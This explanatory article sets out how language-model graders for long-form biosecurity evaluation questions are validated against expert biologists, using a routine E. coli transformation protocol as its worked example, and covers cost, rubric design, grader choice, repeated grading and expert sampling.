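# Validating AI graders of biosecurity questions against human experts

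## What is graded, and why models now do it

Companies that build large language models test how much these models could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts these tests into three methods: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks; red-team exercises, in which people probe a model adversarially; and controlled studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Developers design benchmarks to be easy to repeat and usually mark them automatically. Automatic marking is simple when the model picks an option from a list, but written answers, such as a page of laboratory instructions, have to be read, and developers now often use another language model to read them.

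A long-form biology question asks for an answer in free text, often a multi-step laboratory protocol. The grader compares the answer with a rubric, the written scoring guide, which may consist of rubric items, single elements that a grader can mark present or absent. A grade given by a qualified biologist is an expert reference grade. An autograder is a language model that receives the question, the rubric and the answer, and returns a score. Much of the literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses that phrase only for models that choose the better of two answers or give a yes-or-no verdict.

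Closed questions are far easier to mark, and developers use a lot of them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates that automatically marked closed questions make up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. But a model can answer a closed question correctly by ruling out the wrong options, which nobody working in a lab is given. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen), the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, gives this as one of two reasons for preferring open questions. The other is that people ask chatbots open questions in real life. Ho and Berg also found that most public sets of closed questions had saturated, meaning that models were nearing full marks.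 *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks are no longer informative, although a harder group still separates one model from another.

Closed formats can still be useful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which the model must pick out every true statement from a set of four to ten. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, and a script can still grade the answers. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one such test, on virology. The model scored only 52 percent, but that was higher than the score of every human specialist who had taken the test. Since closed questions can be this hard, difficulty alone is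 a weak reason to use open ones. A better reason is that a list of options shows the model the crucial step, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model would have thought of it unaided.

### One item, from question to score

A teaching laboratory might ask students to describe how to put a plasmid carrying a kanamycin resistance gene into chemically competent *E. coli*, and how to find the cells that took it up. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA, competent cells have been prepared to let DNA in, and kanamycin is an antibiotic. This procedure, called bacterial transformation, is routine in molecular biology. An eight-item rubric for the question, and an invented answer from one model, might look like this.

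| Rubric item | In the answer | Expert's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Thaw the competent cells on ice | Yes | 1 |
| Add a small amount of plasmid and mix gently | Yes | 1 |
| Keep the mixture on ice for 20 to 30 minutes | Yes, 30 minutes | 1 |
| Heat to 42 °C for 30 to 60 seconds | Yes, 45 seconds | 1 |
| Return to ice for about two minutes | Yes | 1 |
| Add medium without antibiotic and incubate at 37 °C for about an hour | Yes | 1 |
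| Spread the cells on agar containing kanamycin | "Spread on agar plates" | 0 |
| Incubate the plates overnight at 37 °C | Yes | 1 |

The expert awards seven points out of eight, or 0.875, but the experiment would fail. On plates without kanamycin every cell grows, and the few that carry the plasmid are lost among the rest. This is a feasibility error, a mistake or omission that makes a protocol fail however complete the text looks. When points are simply added up, it lowers the score by only one point.

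Other scoring rules would treat the answer above differently. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people with biological-threat tasks, and participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for later steps in the same category. Under that rule, the answer would also lose credit for the overnight incubation and drop to six, while an answer that left out the heating step would score only three. SecureBio's open-answer test, World Class Bio, has must-not-have criteria as well as must-have ones, so a rubric can penalise plain agar directly. The UK institute's sample instructions use four grades (correct, partially correct, incorrect, no answer), and this answer would probably be graded partially correct.

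Now suppose an autograder marks the answer. It gives credit for the seventh item just because the opening line mentions kanamycin resistance, so the answer scores eight out of eight. That score is too high by one eighth of the scale.

This marking requires very little knowledge of bacteria. The UK institute's instructions describe the marking guidance as exhaustive and forbid the grader to use outside information when it marks an answer correct. The rubric supplies the biology, so the grader only has to recognise a rubric item when the answer words it differently. A language model can do that, and so can a person who knows little biology. The drawback is that an answer may lose no marks for a fatal mistake that the rubric's author did not foresee.

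Some evaluators reject autograders for this kind of work. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) hold that open-ended, long-form questions rule out automated evaluation, and they had 15 specialists rate 942 answers instead. The specialists used their own knowledge to rate each answer on five general scales, including accuracy, completeness and safety. The benchmark has no answer key, so an autograder would have had no list of items to match. The objection is a good one against automating that design, but it is much weaker where biologists have already written a rubric for each question.

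### Cost and speed

In OpenAI's 2024 study, an outside expert with a doctorate in virology scored each response, a second expert confirmed the score, and the autograder was then used only as a further check. The UK institute instead has a model grade every response and experts grade a sample, because expert grading of every response is "too expensive and time-consuming to be practical". Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), also from RAND, give the same two reasons in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*.

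Dev and colleagues compared the cost and speed of human and model grading on BioTAQ (Biology Techniques and Questions), a set of 48 questions from the Persaud study, each with one model-written answer and a rubric of between one and 22 items. Three research assistants each marked every rubric item 0 or 1, taking four hours on average. At $60 an hour, one complete grading cost $240, or $5 and five minutes per answer. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did the same work for about $0.16 in 16 seconds, making it 1,500 times cheaper and 900 times faster. Dev and colleagues also calculated the human cost using the pay recommended by Prolific, a crowd-work platform, which comes to about $16 an hour with fees. At that rate, a complete human grading costs about $64, and the model is still 400 times cheaper.

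The gap is so large that the exact prices don't matter. The prices date from July 2025, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly because those models cost more. But even a grader a hundred times as expensive as GPT-4.1 would cost only $16.

The estimate compares GPT-4.1 with three non-expert assistants, none of whom had studied biology beyond the introductory college level. They were colleagues at one institution, chosen because they were available. In its most cautious analysis, the study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between them and GPT-4.1, a modest result from three people and 48 answers. Replacing PhD biologists with a model would presumably save more per answer, but at a risk to accuracy that this comparison cannot measure.

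The estimate also assumes that expert grades already exist. For BioTAQ they did, because three doctoral-level biologists had graded all 48 answers, but the $0.16 doesn't include their time. To account for it roughly, suppose that three experts grade one batch of answers to create the reference, and that without an autograder one expert would have graded each later batch of the same size. Validation takes three expert passes and each later batch saves one, so the evaluator breaks even on the third new batch and gains from the fourth, whatever experts charge per hour. An evaluator who plans to run a question set only once saves no expert time.

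Evaluators usually run a question set more than once, because language models give different answers to the same question on different tries. The UK institute typically collects five answers to each question and averages the grades, both when it searches for the best way to prompt a model and in the final test. SecureBio ran the 96 questions of World Class Bio at least ten times per model, which produced at least 960 answers for each version of a model. At five minutes per answer, the pace of RAND's assistants, one person would need at least 80 hours to read them. SecureBio had access to the two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week. A larger team could finish sooner, if one were available. Ackerman and colleagues gave each of their 15 specialists some 200 to 400 answers, or 3,000 to 6,000 readings in all, which at the same pace would take 250 to 500 hours of work for one model.

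On these figures, repeat runs are the strongest practical reason to use autograders. Testing several checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) multiplies the grading work again, and the experts who could do it are the same people the developer needs to write rubrics and check the autograder.

### Consistency

Human graders tire over a long batch and interpret rubrics differently. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that even expert graders introduce errors and biases. They suggest having several experts grade the same responses, since disagreement can reveal a careless grader or a badly written grading guide. Grading free-text answers in medicine poses a similar problem. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites earlier work in which model graders sometimes gave a more stable consensus than individual human raters, and adds that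 the model grader must itself pass validation.

The case for automation is weaker on consistency than on cost, because an autograder's consistency depends on its settings. Dev and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero and saw so little variation that they ran each grader only once. Many reasoning models do not allow that setting. At the UK institute, taking the most common of five repeated grades improved the autograder's performance, so the repeated grades did not always agree.

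An autograder may also make the same mistake every time. If the one in the transformation example always accepts a mention of kanamycin anywhere in the text, it will pass the faulty plating step on every run, and averaging the runs won't reveal the error. Three biologists who make different mistakes at least correct one another. Consistency does help with comparisons, because two models marked by the same autograder are subject to the same quirks, provided that the quirks don't favour one model's way of writing.

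### Fewer people reading hazardous text

The answers in these tests can pose an information hazard, which is a harm that can come from spreading knowledge, even when the knowledge is true and already published. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many biological evaluations take place before a developer has added its safeguards, so graders may read answers that a public user would never see. An autograder should reduce the number of people who read them.

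Evaluators seldom argue in print that automated grading limits human graders' exposure to hazardous information. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen justify it by cost, speed and breadth, and RAND, in its two studies, by cost and time. The Frontier Model Forum stresses repeatability in its description of benchmarks. When these organisations discuss information hazards, they usually mean the risks of publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers how much to disclose and to whom, and Dev and colleagues withheld the BioTAQ rubrics and grading data. OpenAI's 2024 study comes closest to making the argument directly. OpenAI wrote that every run of the evaluation exposes a new group of people to more information about creating biological threats, and that other developers' studies add to the total, so it tried to keep the number low. It was referring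 to the study's participants, so applying its concern to graders is an inference, though a reasonable one.

How much protection automation gives depends on whom it replaces. A virologist with a decade of threat-assessment experience probably learns little from a model's answer. RAND's research assistants had more to learn, because they read 48 answers on sensitive techniques together with the rubrics, which are in effect corrected answers. Replacing non-experts therefore removes the readers who stood to learn most. Automation also requires sending the text to the grading model. Dev and colleagues ran their graders mainly through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, so an evaluator who automates has to secure a computer system as well as vet people.

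Concern about hazards can also make human grading more necessary. Ackerman and colleagues count their benchmark's lack of an answer key as a safety feature, because a key could leak, but that lack is also part of why they needed 15 people to read the output.

### What experts still have to read

An autograder that agrees with biologists on answers about *E. coli* and kanamycin may still grade hazardous answers poorly, because hazardous questions may require rarer knowledge and their answers may go wrong in ways that harmless ones do not. The only direct check is to have qualified people grade some of the hazardous answers and compare their grades with the autograder's. Persaud and colleagues call their autograder's parity with experts preliminary and say that firm conclusions need a more rigorous study.

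An autograder needs to be checked again when it is used on a new model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that good grading of a weak model's answers does not guarantee good grading of a stronger model's. The BioTAQ answers all came from Mistral-7B, a small model even by 2025 standards. When the UK institute evaluates a new system, it typically has experts grade 50 of that system's answers for each question set. That is about 5 percent of SecureBio's 960 answers, but it would cover all of BioTAQ, which has only 48 answers, one per question, and leave no grading for the autograder to take over. Automation reduces how much hazardous material experts read when each question is answered many times. It reduces the number of experts who read it by less, because each new check still needs two or three of them.

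Cost aside, finding those experts is getting harder because the models are improving. Zhang and colleagues write that evaluation is nearing the point where even human experts cannot reliably judge what these models produce. On World Class Bio, the GPT-5.5 version outscored every specialist except one who had answered only two questions. Specialists whom a model outscores may still be able to grade it, because marking an answer against a rubric is easier than writing the answer, but somebody has to know enough to write the rubric. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* proposes tasks that experts cannot perform but people can still verify, such as predicting the result of an original experiment. For the transformation protocol, verification would mean following the steps and counting colonies the next morning. Evaluators mostly cannot run that test on a hazardous protocol, so they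 have to rely on expert judgement of the text.

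## Choosing the grader model, its instructions and the rubric format

An evaluator who sets up an autograder has to choose a model and decide whether it marks the whole rubric at once or one item at a time, whether it gets a reference answer, how much it reasons before giving a score, and how many times it marks each answer. If the answers are hazardous, someone also has to decide whose computers may process them. The most direct evidence on grading biology answers comes from Dev and colleagues, who tested five grading methods with five models on four datasets that experts had already scored.

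### RAND's comparison of five methods

The single rubric method sends the instructions, scoring scale, question and answer in one request, and the model returns a score. The list-of-items method sends a separate request for each rubric item. The model marks each item 0 or 1, and a script adds up the marks. Criteria decomposition suits holistic scales, such as a single grade from 1 to 6 for an essay. A language model splits the scale into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation program calculates how much each should count. The other two methods rewrite the grader's instructions. In metaprompting, a model redrafts the rubric, adding an expert persona, firmer decision rules and examples. DSPy, a software framework, tries many versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the smallest error on a practice set.

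The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, all since superseded. Two of the four datasets are unrelated to biology. PERSUADE supplied 235 school essays, and HarmBench supplied 596 model responses to harmful requests, scored by how far the model complied. The third dataset, BioTAQ, used the average of the three biologists' scores as the expert reference grade. The fourth, TwistDNA, is an unpublished RAND test in which an AI agent tries to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. Seven models made ten attempts each, and one of three doctoral-level biologists scored each of the 70 logs from 0 to 6. The list-of-items method ran only on the two biology datasets and criteria decomposition only on the other two, so each dataset was graded with four methods.

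Dev and colleagues measured error as normalized mean absolute error, the average distance between autograder and expert scores as a fraction of the scale. If the autograder gives answer *i* the score *aᵢ*, the experts give it *eᵢ*, and the scale for that question spans *rᵢ* points, the error over *n* answers is

(1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*| / *rᵢ*

In the transformation example, the autograder gave eight out of eight points and the expert gave seven, so the error was 0.125. The errors on BioTAQ were as follows.

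| Grader | Single rubric | Item by item | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Non-expert humans | 0.187 | – | – | – |

GPT-4.1 with a single rubric did best, with an error of 0.120, roughly what it would get by misjudging one item in eight on every answer. Item-by-item marking helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. The change was large only for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, moving it from well behind the non-experts to ahead of them. With 48 answers, most of the other differences between the first two columns could be chance. GPT-4.1's 95 percent interval, for example, runs from 0.086 to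 0.163 with a single rubric and from 0.096 to 0.201 item by item. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble keeping track of many criteria at once. The TwistDNA results don't fit that explanation, because item-by-item marking raised the error of all five models there. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.038 to 0.086.

RAND's summary of the study recommends the single rubric as the default and credits it with cutting error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That range comes from TwistDNA and HarmBench, where Dev and colleagues compared their graders with weaker baseline models that also used a single rubric, so it measures the gain from a better model. The evidence for the single rubric as a method comes from comparing methods on the same model, and those results vary a lot. For GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, the single rubric had an error of 0.098, compared with 0.235 for criteria decomposition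 and more than 0.43 for both methods that rewrite instructions. On the school essays, the same model's error was about the same with metaprompting (0.131) as with the single rubric (0.134).

### Why automatic optimization did worse

DSPy had a larger error than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, probably because it was tuned on artificial answers. Expert-graded answers are scarce, and Dev and colleagues wanted to keep the real ones for the final test, so they had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to earn a chosen score. A second model, o4-mini, graded each answer, and the pipeline kept it only if the two scores matched and the text was not a near copy of another answer. An expert then reviewed the remaining answers and corrected wrong grades. DSPy searched for the instructions that gave the smallest error on these artificial answers, but it overfit to them, and the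 instructions it chose did not carry over to real answers.

The matching rule discarded answers on which two models disagreed. This probably made the problem worse, because those answers are the most useful for tuning a grader. After tuning with DSPy, four of the five models had exactly the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, as would happen if the tuned instructions led each model to give every log the same score.

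None of this is an argument against tuning on real answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that the UK institute got its biggest improvements from rewriting the grader's instructions. The institute reviewed the autograder's mistakes, revised the instructions, and tested whether the revision generalised to expert-graded answers it had set aside. This requires expert time, which the artificial practice set was supposed to save.

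### Limits of the RAND result

BioTAQ's answers came from Mistral-7B, a weak model. Weak models tend to leave out whole steps, which is easy to see. A strong model's answer is more likely to include every step but get one detail wrong, which is harder to see. An error of 0.120 on Mistral-7B's answers may therefore not hold for the models that developers now test.

The comparison with non-experts is also less informative than it looks. GPT-4.1's error was 0.053 lower than the three research assistants' average, a statistically significant gap. When Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. However, they calculated that their sample could reliably detect only differences of about 0.080 or more. With a standard error of 0.021, the smaller estimate is compatible with an autograder error anywhere from 0.056 below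 the assistants' to 0.026 above it, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that GPT-4.1 and the assistants grade equally well. The adjusted analysis also seems to make a narrower comparison than its description suggests. Its baseline error is 0.137, while the assistants averaged 0.187, so it probably compares GPT-4.1 with one of the more accurate assistants.

Dev and colleagues add that the datasets may have little room left to show improvements in graders, because some of the remaining error could come from wrong expert grades or ambiguous questions. They did not test reasoning models, but more recent studies did, mostly on other subjects.

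### Which model

A model's size and price are poor guides to how well it grades. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, had two experts and three models mark rubric items as present or absent in answers to 101 tasks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.589, with the reasoning model o4-mini at 0.603, with GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, at 0.605, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four graders with experts on more than 3,400 pairs of response and rubric item, and the best was a small model, GPT-5 mini. The graders generally agreed better with the experts when given a prompt written for the study than when given the one supplied with the dataset.

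Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders explained 0.2 percent. Six configurations of much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores. The models were therefore interchangeable, but no person graded the answers, so the study does not show whether the scores were correct.

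*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) is the test closest to a long-form biology question. It has 149 tasks in which a model extends or modifies a published laboratory protocol, and GPT-5.6 Terra grades the answers. Its developers tried two grader models and found no significant difference in the scores. The same caveat applies here, because two graders can agree when both overlook the same error, such as a missing antibiotic.

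It is better to set a bar in advance and test candidate graders against it. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, accepts a grader only if it passes two checks on an expert-graded sample. The grader's chance-corrected agreement with the majority of experts must be at least as high as the experts' average agreement with one another. It must also have an F1 score of at least 0.80 for failed items, which requires catching most of the real failures and raising few false alarms. The second check matters because failures can be rare. In the transformation answer, for example, a grader that passed all eight items would be right on seven but would miss the one error that ruins the experiment.

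The grader model, instructions and rubric format that work best for one question set may not work best for another. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested whether a model could replace one human rater of student work in economics and medical education. For 91 of 103 criteria, replacing the rater did not lower agreement within the group, but the best configuration varied, and the study recommends checking each task and criterion separately.

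### The whole rubric or one item at a time

The usual argument for grading each rubric item in a separate request is the halo effect. A grader who has just ticked six items in a row may be more likely to tick the seventh, and researchers have documented this in people and similar effects in models. BenchBench-Protocol presents each item separately for that kind of reason, so that a mark reflects only whether the answer meets that item. However, separate requests cost more than a single request covering all the items.

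In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent reasoning models mark nine sets of human-labelled text, both with the whole rubric at once and item by item. None of the sets contained laboratory protocols. Of the 27 comparisons between the two methods, 16 showed accuracy within five percentage points and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed a significant difference, two in each direction, but only the two favouring the whole rubric, both on essays by language learners, survived correction for the number of tests. On the most relevant set, chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked against checklists, using the whole rubric changed the three models' accuracy by −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 points compared with marking item by item. Marking item by item took 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the models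 wrote most of their output per item with either method.

The two ways of grading were similarly accurate, but switching from one to the other changed between 12 and 24 percent of individual marks. Repeating the whole-rubric request changed 7 to 14 percent. An evaluator who cares about one decisive item, such as the kanamycin in the plates, therefore can't assume that it will get the same mark under both.

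A prompt that gives the grader the whole rubric at once can still require a separate judgement on each item. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science, has its grader explain its reasoning on each item of a ten-point rubric and then add up the points. The *MA-Bench* grader instead lists only the items an answer fails, each with quoted evidence and a reason. This list is quicker to read, but any item the grader overlooks counts as a pass, which is the more dangerous mistake for an evaluator who worries about missed flaws.

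### Present or absent, or partial credit

Grader models agree with people more often when they mark yes or no than when they can also give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared graders with human annotators and found that yes-or-no marking scored 0.72 to 0.76 on an agreement measure that runs from 0 to 1, about 0.20 higher than marking with a middle grade for partial credit. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model, graded school science answers. Kappa fell from 0.51 with two categories to 0.34 with five, and the most frequent confusion was between correct and partially correct. Some decline is unavoidable, because more categories leave more room to disagree.

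Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend partial credit for a different reason. They want scores to reveal progress in a model that is close to answering correctly. The two aims are compatible if the rubric has enough items. Eight yes-or-no items, for example, give nine possible totals, and the grader doesn't have to decide how much credit a partly correct answer about heat shock deserves.

Graders also agree more with one another when they use a fixed checklist. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, first had models score answers on a few abstract dimensions. The correlation between model graders was 0.35, and it rose to 0.82 with a checklist written before grading began. The test had no human graders. The checklist includes things an answer must avoid, such as invented citations, and these negative items need careful wording. For example, if the mistake to avoid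 is written as "spreads the cells on plain agar", the answer should lose a point for a "yes", but a grader used to rewarding "yes" may add one. *MA-Bench* had to correct 13 negative items for this kind of reversal.

### A reference answer

Some evaluators give the grader a model answer as well as, or instead of, a list of items. Lin tested what each contributes by removing them from 12 of the examination questions, and measured the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than differences between graders. This share was 0.880 with the official answer and the detailed criteria, and barely changed, to 0.888, without the criteria. When Lin removed the official answer too, the share fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, with graders giving similarly generous marks to all the answers.

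For a laboratory protocol, a detailed rubric contains most of the answer. The item "heat to 42 °C for 30 to 60 seconds" gives the grader the correct values, whereas "describes the heat shock accurately" leaves the grader to supply them from its own knowledge. Lin's result suggests that a rubric of the second kind needs a reference answer. But several procedures may work in biology, and a grader could mark a valid one wrong because it differs from the reference. For example, electroporation, which uses an electric pulse to open the cells, also gets plasmids into *E. coli*, but it doesn't match a heat-shock protocol. The rubric's author therefore has to specify which alternatives count.

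Reference answers are also useful for testing the grader. Lin submitted blank answers and the official answers for grading. All 432 gradings of blank answers gave zero, and the official answers averaged 0.990. This test costs almost nothing and needs no expert grader, but it only catches a badly broken grader.

### Reasoning before the score

Before February 2025, the UK institute found that asking the grader to think step by step and showing it a few correctly graded examples both improved its performance significantly. Many current models reason before they answer without being told to, and the evaluator controls only how much they reason.

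More reasoning gives small and uneven gains. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) compared five OpenAI and Google models with human raters on 900 short conversations in which school students explained their mathematics. GPT-5.4 improved from a kappa of 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 with a little, then levelled off. Its two smaller versions got worse with a little reasoning and recovered with more. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, with a kappa between 0.788 and 0.794 at every setting. Rao and Callison-Burch found that high effort changed each model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but cost 25 to 108 percent more than medium effort.

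In Lin's study, extra effort hardly changed the average score, but it reduced the typical variation between the cheapest grader's repeated scores for one answer from 0.080 to 0.038 of full marks. Effort began to affect the scores themselves only after Lin removed both the criteria and the official answer. This fits the rest of the evidence that matching an answer to a good rubric takes little thought, while reasoning helps when the grader has to work out for itself what is correct. The grader has to do this when a protocol contains a mistake that no rubric item covers, but instructions that confine it to the rubric prevent it from using what it works out. The *FrontierScience* prompt tells the grader to follow the rubric even where it judges the rubric to be wrong.

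### Repeated grades and panels

The same model can give the same answer different marks, so evaluators often grade several times and combine the results. The way they combine them can change the score. Suppose the expert gives an answer seven out of eight, withholding credit only for the kanamycin item. The autograder grades it five times, wrongly crediting that item in four runs and marking everything else correctly. A majority vote on each item gives eight out of eight. Averaging the totals gives 7.8, which is still too high but shows that the runs disagreed.

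Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that taking the most common of several grades helped less than improving the instructions, and that using more than ten grades added little. Newer models seem to benefit less from repeated grading. Frohn found that a majority vote of up to seven grades never raised kappa by more than 0.02 over a single grade, because the models nearly always gave the same grade each time. *Rubricon* reports similar consistency for GPT-5 mini, whose marks agreed on 97.2 percent of items across eight runs. Frohn also tested temperature, the setting for randomness, which Dev and colleagues fixed at zero. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, had a kappa of 0.564 at zero and 0.750 at the ordinary setting of one. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 0.668 to 0.756, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. A temperature of zero makes results easier to reproduce, but it may make a small grader's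 results worse.

Repeated grading can also identify answers that a person should check. Deng and colleagues graded each answer ten times and accepted the result only if enough of the runs agreed. This method doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time. With two categories, a strict threshold raised accuracy on the accepted answers from 77.4 to 81.1 percent and left about 14 percent of answers for human graders. With five categories, it left 46 percent. At the lower rate, experts would have to grade about 140 of SecureBio's 960 World Class Bio answers.

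Combining different models should deal with that only if they make different errors, and mostly they don't. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 marks that one grader, a classifier called Jev, had got wrong with high confidence, and checked the marks that three language models from different companies had given in the same cases. They had given the same wrong mark in 96 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. The median of several graders was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader.

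Letting grader models discuss their marks raises agreement but does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three models graded spoken examinations. At first, Gemini gave an average of 16.3 points out of 20 and Claude gave 13.0. After the models had seen one another's assessments, the share of marks on which all three agreed rose from 29 to 74 percent, but Gemini still marked about a point higher than Claude. Lin concludes that one grader is enough and that a panel mainly protects against an unlucky choice of grader. Evaluators who have tested their grader against experts need that protection less.

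### Where the text may be processed

Each of these choices affects how much hazardous text leaves the evaluator's control. An answer goes to the grader once with a single rubric, but once per item with item-by-item marking, which means 22 times for BioTAQ's longest rubric. Repeated grading multiplies that number. Methods that optimise the instructions expose more text. Metaprompting gives a model the rubric and a sample of the questions, and the practice set for DSPy required a model to write new answers at chosen scores. For a hazardous question, those answers would be new hazardous text, if the model did not refuse to write them.

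The route that text takes to the grader matters, as well as the amount sent. Dev and colleagues switched from their usual cloud services to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own APIs when they needed to send requests faster, for instance to run DSPy. Rao and Callison-Burch reached one of their graders, DeepSeek, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whichever company is hosting the model. In one set of runs, 15 companies answered 698 requests. This was harmless because the material was public essays and chat logs, but with a hazardous protocol, an evaluator would have had to vet all 15 companies. Evaluators should therefore name the permitted hosts in advance and block the rest.

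Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines avoids outside companies. Deng and colleagues did this with their university's computing service. The evidence that small models grade well with a detailed rubric makes this option more attractive than it was when good grading seemed to need the largest commercial models. Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight classifier with 27 billion parameters, was significantly less accurate than the language models in only five of Rao and Callison-Burch's 27 item-by-item comparisons. It returns a probability for each permitted mark but no explanation, so an expert who disagrees with a mark cannot see what led to it. Any small grader still calls for caution, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ was more than twice GPT-4.1's under the same single rubric. A local model has to pass the same comparison with experts as a commercial one.

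## Collecting expert grades for comparison

A comparison with expert grades can only reveal mistakes the autograder makes on the chosen answers, so which answers are chosen matters as much as how many.

### Which answers to grade

In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a harmless test from the UK institute in which a model must explain how to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without spreading the new gene through its pollen. An autograder scores each answer from 0 to 10. An answer that scores 5 or more counts as feasible, meaning that no essential component is missing. For each task, the institute picks five feasible answers at random and gives them to two experts. On the petunia task, the experts downgraded more than 70 percent of the answers they checked. The rubric required an answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the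 cell, but the autograder often accepted a generic one.

This is an efficient way to find false passes, answers that the autograder passes and experts fail, but it cannot find false fails, where the autograder fails an answer that experts would pass. Pencharz and colleagues expect some false fails, because an answer that uses a valid method missing from the rubric gets a low score. Under their sampling scheme, no expert would read such an answer. A full check therefore includes answers that the autograder failed, and extra answers near the pass mark, where a single rubric item can change the verdict.

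The answers should also come from both weak and strong models, since strong models make subtler mistakes. The UK institute repeats its expert check when a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar model family. Human answers should be included too if the evaluator plans to compare models with people. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen compare the share of answers that experts mark correct with the share the autograder marks correct, for people and for different models, to check whether the autograder is biased towards any of these groups.

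Experts should also grade some answers from every topic, because their agreement with a model can vary widely within a task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the task. A sample that covers every topic can still include answers from too few models. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, spread its 198 human-checked answers across subject areas but took all of them from GPT-4o mini.

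Experts should record a mark for each rubric item and also say whether the protocol would work. Both are useful because, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains, a grader can get most of its small decisions right and still combine them into a wrong final label.

### Why a random sample is not enough

Suppose experts would fail 10 percent of a strong model's answers. A random sample of 50, the number the UK institute usually has experts grade for each question set, would contain five flawed answers on average, with a one in four chance of three or fewer. Researchers would learn a lot from this sample about how the autograder treats good answers, but almost nothing about whether it catches bad ones. A weak model creates the opposite problem because few of its answers are good.

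The remedy is to sample some groups more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which the autograder scores every answer and experts then grade a subset, chosen with probabilities the evaluator sets. Each expert-graded answer can therefore stand for a known number of ungraded ones. Here is an invented example with 960 answers, the number that SecureBio's ten runs of World Class Bio produce.

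| Autograder's verdict | All answers | Graded by experts | Failed by experts | Estimated failures among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 800 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| Fail | 160 | 80 | 72 | 144 |

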